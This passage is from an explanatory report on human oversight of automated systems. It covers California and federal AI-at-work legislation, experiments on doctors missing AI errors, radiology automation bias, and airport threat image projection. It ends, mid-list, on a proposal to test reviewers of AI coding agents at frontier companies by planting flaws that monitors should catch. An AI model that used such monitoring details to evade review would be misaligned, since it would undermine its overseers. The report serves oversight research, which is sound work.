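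National Nurses United, a nurses' union, had urged Newsom to sign both health care bills. It argued that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients, but that "the corporations want machines to overrule us" and want nurses to keep quiet about it. It said a state that trusts nurses enough to license them should also trust them to disagree with a machine. Newsom's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), puts AB 1979 under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". Both sides agree that clinicians should have the last word, but they disagree about whether a general employment regulator should protect clinicians who use it.

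### SB 947: what the reviewer of a dismissal must do

SB 947 deals with software that judges workers. It applies to public and private employers of any size, although a union can waive it in a contract that protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one *primarily*, they must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) sets these terms for the review:

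| | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer does | Corroborates the decision | Any duty to speak to the employee |
| What the reviewer sees | Either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews or witness interviews | Any duty to look at both, or to learn how the system works |
| What the reviewer can change | The employer may not use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that the employer cannot corroborate | Any power to stop a dismissal that the employer bases on other grounds |

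The review requirement is weakest on the choice of evidence. Suppose the hospital also has software that scores nurses on how often they follow sepsis alerts, and it recommends dismissing the nurse who overrode her alert. A reviewer could see in the alert log that she did not follow the alerts, and confirm the score from the same data that produced it. A careful reviewer would check the patients' records, find that some alerts were wrong and reject the score as misleading, but the law does not require the reviewer to check those records. In the Amsterdam case, by contrast, Uber won only against the driver it had interviewed.

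Lawyers are advising employers to do more than the statute requires. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use. The firm also recommends a trained reviewer and a written record of each review, neither of which the law requires.

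An employer that relied primarily on the software must give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, when it announces the decision. The notice must state that:

- the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
- a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- the employee can contact a named person for more information and ask for a description of their own data that the system used;
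- the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using these rights.

The law provides no appeal, and the contact person has to supply information but doesn't have to reconsider the decision. An employee who thinks the review was a sham can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who may investigate, and a public prosecutor can also sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, much less than it costs to employ a competent reviewer. CDF Labor Law expects that the commissioner could also order reinstatement.

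SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employer that believes it did not rely primarily on the system sends no notice, so the employee may never learn that a system was used.

Legislators added the word "primarily" during the bill's passage. An earlier draft required a notice whenever software had assisted with a decision. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in 2025, and the National Law Review reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The narrower requirement addresses that objection, but it also gives employers an incentive to understate how much they relied on the software.

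Legislators also removed a proposed right for workers to sue for damages themselves, and replaced a right to a copy of their last 12 months of data with a right to a description of it. A ban on using customer ratings as the only or main input, listed in a June analysis from the California Legislature, is also missing from the final text. The final rules on dismissal no longer mention "deactivation", the term ride-hailing companies use for closing a driver's account, and refer to employees instead of workers. The law may therefore not cover drivers like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam.

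Its supporters still regard it as a breakthrough. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, made a more modest claim in the governor's announcement, saying that SB 947 and three other bills show how to "begin to put guardrails on AI at work".

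### What nurses describe

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the research organisation AI Now Institute, describes what overriding and correcting AI can be like on a ward. Wells and Park compiled an inventory of AI tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it with feedback from a workshop. They also examined in depth three tools used for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting.

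The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real ones. She had asked for the night off but is working it because all week she could not find anyone on staff who could override the AI scheduling system. She checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. A remote nurse whose name she never learns interrupts her visit to one patient and sends her to another. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Wells and Park add that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

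Susan is a composite character, so her story can show what kind of thing goes wrong but not how often. Nurses with bad experiences may also be more willing to join a focus group, so the report cannot establish what share of hospitals leave staff without a working override. It does identify a different problem from the threat of punishment that AB 2575 addressed. Susan cannot override the schedule, and she cannot find anyone who can.

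None of the three California bills would have helped her. AB 1979 and AB 2575 define clinical decision support as AI that aids decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment, which probably excludes staff rosters. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal. But a schedule that leaves a ward short of nurses also gives each nurse less time to check an alert.

### The federal Right to Override Act

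Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. It would require health care employers to let professionals promptly override an AI output when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train them in how and when to override, and in the tool's limitations and possible biases. This training would provide much of the information that California's legislature cut from AB 2575.

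S. 2997 also forbids punishment for overrides that follow its rules. Its definition of punishment includes a worse schedule, a poor performance review or the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital. The bill does not protect reliance on the tool, which AB 2575 would have protected. The US Labor Department would handle retaliation complaints and could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

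Unlike the California bills, this bill includes a partial reporting process. Employers would have to let professionals give feedback on the tools, including on wrong or biased outputs that they often have to override. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union, would meet every quarter to review how the employer's policies were working and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review these suggestions and look for patterns in the staff's feedback. The bill would also ban retaliation against anyone who asks the employer for help with a concern about a tool, even if no one has broken the law, so it covers ordinary faults that the EU's whistleblowing rules leave out. But it would not require the employer to correct the tool or reply to the person who reported the problem.

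The most unusual provision would bar employers from sharing *override data* about a named professional, or about a group small enough for others to infer who its members are. Override data means any record of whether staff followed or departed from a tool's outputs. The ban would make it harder to build the kind of compliance score that threatened the nurse in the example. It has exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal proceedings, so her record of overrides could still be disclosed in a malpractice case.

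The bill lets employers review how well the tools perform, so a hospital could still count overrides across a large department. A safety team that saw many rejected sepsis alerts would want to ask the nurses why they rejected them. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether the staff who run the software could give the safety team a nurse's name. An exception modelled on NASA's confidential handling of pilots' reports would let the safety team see names but keep them from the managers who write performance reviews. The team could then investigate a tool without the override log being used to discipline nurses.

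## An experiment on whether doctors notice a failing AI

The California and federal bills aimed to protect clinicians who override an AI tool, but clinicians will override a tool only if they notice that it is wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice when an AI's advice got steadily worse. Most did not report noticing, and their own diagnoses got worse along with the advice.

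### Forty heart sounds

The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors, though the study describes them all as physicians. Each person listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with "abnormal" mainly meaning a murmur. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and the screen showed two visualisations of the sound.

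An AI system also gave a recommendation on each recording. The researchers told participants that it had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand to control how often it was wrong. Its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In total, 20 of its 40 recommendations were wrong.

As an extra clue, the sound and image in the last block came from different recordings, so an attentive participant could notice that they did not match.

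Schlicker and colleagues randomly split the participants into two groups of 24. The advice-first group saw the AI's recommendation, then heard the recording and answered. The judgment-first group heard the recording and answered unaided, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call the second arrangement *cognitive forcing*, because people have to think about a case before a machine's answer can influence them. The researchers expected it to help people catch errors. The first answers also gave them a baseline for how well people did without the AI.

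Participants rated their confidence after every answer and their trust in the system after every fifth sound, both on a scale from 1 to 5. At the end, they completed a questionnaire that gave them a chance to mention the decline and included a direct question about whether the system had changed.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. The judgment-first group's unaided first answers did not get significantly worse, so the AI's bad advice probably caused the drop, rather than harder sounds in later blocks or tiredness.

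All of the AI's recommendations in the last block were wrong, and participants rejected them 58% of the time.

Their average trust in the AI fell surprisingly little, from 3.40 to 3.03 (almost exactly "neutral" on the scale), although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Average confidence fell by a similar amount, from 3.39 to 3.04. But in the judgment-first group, confidence in the unaided answers had dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth.

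Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants may have blamed themselves for the growing disagreement with a system they believed to be 96% accurate. The blocks always came in the same order, so confidence might also have dropped for another reason, such as fatigue too mild to affect their accuracy.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block the advice-first group scored 65% and the judgment-first group only 52%, barely better than guessing.

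The AI was always wrong in that block, so it disagreed with a participant's first answer only when that answer was right. Anyone who changed an answer to match the AI therefore gave up a correct one. The judgment-first group lost its accuracy because many participants who had listened to the recording and entered the right answer then switched to the AI's wrong one.

The safest conclusion is that cognitive forcing brought no benefit in this task. The evidence is too weak to show that judging first makes people worse at catching errors. Scores varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 23 and 27 percentage points. With 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block was about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A test across all four blocks found different patterns in the two groups but no overall difference between them.

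Doctors' revisions can also be useful when the AI is working. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their assessments. Some changed a classification because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital that makes its doctors judge first would want to record the reason for each change, because the same change can have either cause.

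Judging first may also help doctors maintain their skills. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. But judging first takes longer, and a busy department may not accept the delay for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

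### Two standards of success

Whether the participants' oversight succeeded depends on what their performance is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards: people working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people alone.

| Block | AI alone | People with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
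| 1 | 90% | 81% | No | No shortfall reported |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

No block met both standards. While the AI worked well, people made the results worse by rejecting good advice. Once it started to fail, they corrected some of its errors but would have done better without it. The comparison with people working alone uses only the 24 participants in the judgment-first group.

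Each standard suits a different decision. A hospital considering letting an AI work unsupervised should ask whether adding a doctor improves on the AI. One that now relies on doctors should ask whether adding the AI leaves patients worse off. Either standard can be too easy to pass. The first was in the last block, where tossing a coin would have beaten the AI. The second could become so if long use of AI erodes doctors' skills, because they will then do worse alone and the combination could pass without improving.

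An older trial that Sánchez reviews gave a split result like that of the first block. Doctors who could use GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors without it scored 74% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors did no worse with the AI than without it, but they did much worse than the AI alone.

### What this means for a reporting pathway

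Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline without being asked. When asked directly in the questionnaire, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it. A reporting pathway that relies on users to flag problems would have received no warning of the decline from the other 42, however good its triage and review were.

If enough doctors use an AI, a few observant ones may be enough to catch a fault. If each doctor independently had a 12.5% chance of noticing, at least one would notice 33% of the time in a department of three and 98% of the time in a department of 30. If only half of those who noticed filed a report, the chance of at least one report would be 18% and 86%. A small clinic with its own reporting system could therefore easily miss a fault that a large hospital, or several clinics sharing their reports, would find. The 12.5% rate comes from an AI that was wrong half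 the time over the session and always wrong at the end, and fewer doctors would probably notice a milder fault.

Asking tripled the number who said they had noticed, which suggests that hospitals should regularly ask users whether a tool has changed instead of waiting for complaints. Some of the extra 12 people may have said yes because the question put the idea in their heads. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a group whose AI stayed reliable.

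People also rejected many individual recommendations without concluding that the system was failing. This is understandable, since even a tool with 96% accuracy makes mistakes, so any one of them can look normal. A reporting form should therefore accept reports of a single wrong output and leave the reviewer to look for a pattern.

Software could find the pattern even if nobody filed a report. In the last block, participants disagreed with the AI on 58% of the sounds. In the first block, the AI made one error and participants were 81% accurate, so they can have disagreed with it on at most 29%. Disagreement therefore at least doubled, a clear change that a program could have detected by comparing the AI's recommendations with the final answers. The program could not have determined whether the people or the AI had got worse, but it could have alerted a safety team to check. Schlicker and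 colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a doctor under time pressure to track a tool's performance across many patients.

Even users who notice faults may stop reporting them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that a European university hospital piloted with 28 physicians and then opened to all its clinicians. Over the next five months 1,028 people used it, but they gave less feedback than the hospital had received in the one-month pilot. Yuksel infers that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and recommends adding automated monitoring to user reports. Better performance or fewer new questions might also explain some of the drop.

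### Limits of the experiment

The task was much narrower than a doctor's real work. Participants could not examine a patient, check vital signs or ask a colleague, any of which might have exposed the AI's errors. But a real clinic also has interruptions, tired staff and time pressure, which would make errors harder to catch, so the experiment may overstate or understate how well doctors notice a failing AI.

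The failure was also unusually abrupt. The AI went from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, far faster than an AI that becomes outdated as patients or equipment change. An abrupt failure should be easier to notice, which makes the low figures more worrying. However, 40 cases gave participants little time to learn what normal performance looked like, and they received no feedback on whether their answers were correct. The last block also combined useless advice with mismatched images, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the low scores there.

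Participants had no way to report a fault during the task, so the study measures what they noticed, not what they would have reported. It also wasn't clearly their job to monitor the AI. Schlicker and colleagues call for further studies with training and a clearly specified oversight role. People with that role might have watched the system more closely, though the operator in Tempe was looking at her phone despite having that job.

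Finally, nearly half the participants had no professional experience. The researchers found that experience made no difference to the results, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Experienced readers and wrong advice

Earlier experiments on medical images give a better idea of how much experience helps. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. They assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

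| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on such cases would have seen no reason to prefer the very experienced radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still got more than half of the cases wrong. The radiologists saw an AI suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how they would have done on the same images without one.

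In a smaller experiment on brain scans, false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers with false AI findings of aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its false findings. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the contrast with the mammography study suggests that how well experts resist bad advice depends on the task.

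Researchers running experiments like these make the AI wrong far more often than a working product would be, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to study its errors. The experiments can show that bad advice sways people, but not how often this happens in a hospital. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the same caution about a newer experiment, in which six readers used an AI with a 30% error rate.

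In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggested that systems could display a confidence score for each output. This would help if the score falls when the AI is likely to be wrong, but it could do harm if the score stays high. Pesapane, a researcher quoted in AuntMinnieEurope, warns that a confident algorithm "can also make an error more persuasive".

### Errors in discharge summaries

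Doctors now also check AI-drafted text, and how well they do this depends heavily on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 trial at a children's emergency department. An AI model had drafted 58 of the 117 discharge documents analysed, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing them.

The doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that the AI had added without support in the patient's record, but they corrected wrongly expanded abbreviations in only 6 of 22 cases. A doctor who has just seen the child can easily spot an invented symptom. But a wrong expansion can look plausible because the same letters often stand for several medical terms, and the doctor has to check the original note to see which one its author meant.

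Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, and families understood the documents about equally well whether or not AI had drafted them. The experiment covered only one department and fairly few documents, so a rare but dangerous error might not have come up.

The trial also shows why the number of edits is a poor measure of oversight. Doctors changed 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place, so a manager who saw only the edit rate would probably think they were checking more carefully than they were. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's drafts with the signed versions to find errors that survived. Someone would also have to establish the correct text, since an unchanged sentence may have been right.

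*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review of drafts reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, since the reader has to realise that something is absent. The radiologist looking at an unmarked scan has much the same problem.

### Why a good average is not enough

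The best evidence in favour of combining doctors with AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

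Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. With AI, they did not raise more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds would have revealed additional misses. These were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but chance could explain the difference. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

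These results are much stronger evidence about screening than any of the laboratory experiments, because they come from a very large sample of real patients. The combination of radiologists and AI clearly met the second of the two standards. The trial could not test the first, because it had no group that relied on the AI alone.

The trial also did not test whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also helped them detect cancers. The trial compared this whole procedure with the old one, so the improvement could come from cancers that the AI pointed out and radiologists would have overlooked, even if the radiologists rarely found a cancer that the AI had missed. A mistaken low score could even make such a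 missed cancer harder to find, because only one radiologist would read the image.

The average says little about those cases because they are rare. Overall accuracy combines two figures:

accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × accuracy on those) + (share where it is wrong × accuracy on those)

Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of mammograms, and radiologists read 82.3% of the rest correctly, the same rate as the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If they never caught the AI's errors, their overall accuracy would be 80.7%. If wrong advice had no effect on them, it would be 82.3%. Many studies would be too small to detect this difference of less than two percentage points.

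That is tolerable as long as the AI keeps working. But if a software update or a new scanner raised its error rate from 2% to 50%, radiologists who never caught an error would drop to 41%, while those immune to bad advice would stay at 82.3%. The two groups would have looked almost the same before the fault. The Swedish trial could not have shown which kind of radiologist took part, because its AI was working normally.

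Average quality can also hide how serious the errors are. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes in which doctors typically changed only 9% of the text. Yet 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. A hospital that looked only at how much doctors edited might decide that the notes hardly needed checking.

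A hospital that wants to know whether its staff would catch an AI failure has to measure their accuracy separately on cases where the AI is wrong. It can wait until there are enough real errors, which may take years with a good tool, or it can plant errors during ordinary work, as airports do to test baggage screeners.

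## Airport baggage screening: testing reviewers with planted threats

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, but almost every bag is harmless. Like a doctor checking an AI tool that is usually right, a screener could work for years without learning whether she would catch a real threat. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection* (TIP), software that inserts images of threats into the X-rays she reviews and records how many she finds.

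### From planted image to stored result

A single test takes only moments:

1. The software picks a stored X-ray picture of a threat and merges it with the image of a passenger's bag. The screener gets no sign that this has happened.
2. She presses a button if she suspects a threat. Otherwise she lets the bag through.
3. The system then reveals the test. If she found the planted threat, the picture disappears and she examines the real bag again. If she missed it, a message shows her what she overlooked. If she pressed the button and the software had planted nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
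4. The system stores the result under her personal login.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, required a message after every press of the button, every missed test and every projection that visibly failed. It also required systems to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

Those rules allow two kinds of planted image. The software can insert a picture of a threat into the image of a real bag, as above, or show a complete image of another bag that contains a threat. Complete images look more natural, but they only work where the screener cannot see the bags going into the machine. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags.

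### Who requires the tests and what the scores decide

The United Kingdom regulates threat image projection (TIP) for cabin baggage under its national aviation security programme, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* by QinetiQ, the contractor that manages the images. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* (2025) lists the image sets that UK airports may install.

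Under the EU regulation as adopted in 2015 (on EUR-Lex), X-ray screeners need at least six hours of classroom or computer training every six months. On-the-job threat image projection (TIP) can replace this training if the image library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of her working hours on the machine. Screeners must also renew their certification at least every three years by passing an image test and a job performance evaluation. At many airports, a screener whose TIP score falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before she returns to the X-ray machine.

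In the United States, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires operational tests of screeners and bars anyone who fails one from the task concerned until they have retrained. It does not mention threat image projection (TIP) by name, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most US airport screening, made TIP part of its own policy. TSA's airport managers had to check scores every month and retrain anyone below a secret target, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

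The same audit found that the TSA's records were incomplete. Nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. The agency had also switched TIP off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software, so nobody was testing the screeners who used those machines. GAO now lists its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

### Planted threats and automatic alarms

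Many screeners now work with an explosive detection system, which analyses the image and raises an alarm if it finds explosive material, if an object blocks its view or if the contents are too dense to analyse. A person then decides whether the alarm is justified. The EU rules let TIP run on these systems as long as it does not interfere with their normal operation.

When a machine automatically marks possible explosives, the screener has to judge the marked areas and search everything else for guns, knives and any explosives the machine missed. A planted bomb that the machine has marked tests the first task, and an unmarked one tests the second. An airport that combined the results could report a good average even if its screeners rarely found anything the machine had missed, much as radiologists can look accurate until their AI is wrong. Buser and colleagues studied machines without automatic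 explosive detection, so their figures may not hold where a machine has already marked the image.

### Telling ability from caution

An airport usually summarizes a screener's results as her *hit rate*, H, the share of planted threats she catches. The hit rate can mislead on its own, because a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. A full assessment also needs her *false-alarm rate*, F, the share of harmless bags in which she reports a threat.

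Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates. It assumes that every bag gives the screener some amount of evidence for a threat. Harmless bags usually give little and dangerous ones more, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The screener presses the button when the evidence passes her personal cutoff. Two numbers then describe her:

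d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and so how well she can tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of her cutoff. At zero, she misses threats and raises false alarms at equal rates, and a higher value means she requires more evidence before she stops a bag.

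| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −1.88 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Threats missed per 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless bags stopped per 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

The screeners are equally able, but B misses twice as many threats because she needs more evidence before stopping a bag. An airport that looked only at hit rates would probably train B to recognize bombs, which she may not need. She could match A's hit rate by stopping more bags, and her supervisor might find that pressure to keep the queue moving has made her reluctant to do so. To catch 80% of threats while still stopping only 3% of harmless bags, she would have to raise her d′ to 2.72, which would require better skills or a clearer image.

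Few airports can do this calculation. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those were not false alarms because they held too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Airports that use complete images could solve the problem by also planting images of bags they know to be harmless.

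### Why people miss rare threats

How often threats appear affects where people put their cutoff. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Later experiments found the same effect with X-ray images of threats and with newly trained airport screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) attributes the extra misses to a shift in how people respond. In the terms above, c rises, as it does between A and B.

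The shift is not simply laziness. Someone who wants to give as many correct answers as possible should place the cutoff at

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of bags that contain a threat. If half of them do, the best cutoff is zero. If one in a hundred does, it is about 2.2 for a screener with A's ability, and she would then miss 87% of threats. She would still be right about 99% of the time, since nearly all the bags are harmless. The policy is terrible only because a missed bomb costs so much more than an unnecessary search, and a screener who never meets a bomb has little in her daily experience to remind her of that.

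TIP is meant to keep the screener alert by increasing the number of threats she sees and giving her immediate feedback. As long as planted threats look like real ones, she has to watch for both. However, a rate of 1% to 4% is still low by the standards of these experiments, so TIP may only partly offset the effect.

People who review an AI's output face the same problem when the AI becomes more accurate. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, its errors are as rare as the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment. Half of the AI's recommendations in the heart-sound experiment were wrong, so doctors checking a more accurate tool might catch an even smaller share of its errors.

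### How far to trust a score

The study by Buser and colleagues is the best check on whether TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It covers about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. The researchers compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

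Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests. Each additional standard deviation in TIP score went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, so the scores help to identify stronger and weaker screeners. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, less than their TIP hit rate, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% on planted images will probably not find 90% of real threats.

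Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted threat images, and the screeners found 34% unrealistic. In some images, the threat fitted badly with the objects around it. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners found 65% of images unrealistic when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was inside a bag. Screeners who learn to look for odd images could earn high scores without getting any better at finding weapons. The researchers recommend planting more threats in bags but keeping some in trays so that screeners continue to check trays.

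Screeners may also come to recognise the images. The average hit rate at the airport rose to about 90% over the four years, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity. Either way, the test became less useful for comparing screeners because nearly all of them scored close to the maximum. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

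Chance also affects scores, because one screener may get harder images than another. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, took 125 planted threats per screener on average. Reaching 0.8, the usual minimum for decisions with consequences for an individual, took 214. By the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 took 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

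This casts doubt on monthly checks like the TSA's. The average screener in the study saw about 58 planted threats a month, which gives a reliability of only about 0.5 by the same method. Unless American screeners see many more, some who miss the target in a given month are probably just unlucky.

The same calculation applies to a hospital. If it planted an error in one scan out of 50, each radiologist would have to read 5,000 scans to encounter 100 planted errors. By pooling the results, the hospital could get a useful detection rate for the whole department much sooner, and that is enough to decide whether to keep relying on the AI tool.

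Planted images cannot replace covert tests because they test only how screeners read X-rays. An auditor with a real knife tests the bag search and the pat-down as well. Buser and colleagues are also concerned that when the system reports that it has planted nothing, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, although that is when the threat could be real.

### Keeping a planted error away from patients and machines

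Threat image projection (TIP) is safe largely because the planted threat exists only on a screen. The software keeps track of which images it has altered and removes the fake threat after the screener responds, and the screener then looks at the real bag again. Planting an error in medical or industrial work can be riskier, because people or machines may act on it.

A hospital could test a radiologist by adding an old brain scan with a known bleed to her list under an invented name. The scan would not endanger anyone directly, but if she found the bleed and phoned the neurosurgeons, they might prepare to treat a nonexistent patient while a real patient waited. The system would therefore have to reveal the test as soon as she entered her finding, before she called them. It would also have to keep the false report out of hospital records and statistics.

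A false AI output about a real patient is much more dangerous than a planted threat in a baggage scan, which is why AESIA, the Spanish agency, would keep its forced errors out of live use. Planting them in live use would require a way to block the resulting order that does not depend on the person being tested and still works if the testing software crashes. A faulty command to a machine would need the same safeguard. Where nobody can guarantee it, a simulator is the better choice.

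US clinical laboratories already use a safe version of planted tests. Regulators require them to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients. A wrong result on a planted sample harms no one because no treatment depends on it.

### A proposal to test the people who review AI agents

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, cite the laboratory rules and TIP as precedents for a test of AI companies. The report concerns the AI agents that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use to write code and run experiments for building the next AI systems. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 of these agents at work at any one time. Other AI systems monitor the agents and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers check a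 few of the flagged cases.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches human safety review. They infer from OpenAI's reporting that the share is 0.001% to 0.01% for its coding sessions. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session records a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged records, at most one in a million of all sessions, after software has filtered and summarised them.

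The percentage sounds alarming, but it cannot show whether review works. Fifty well-chosen cases might include every serious problem, while a random 1% sample would miss most of them. To find out, Pistillo and colleagues would have companies plant flaws throughout the agents' work in controlled tests, for example a code change with a hidden weakness, and report two measures:

- The *miss rate* is the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify.
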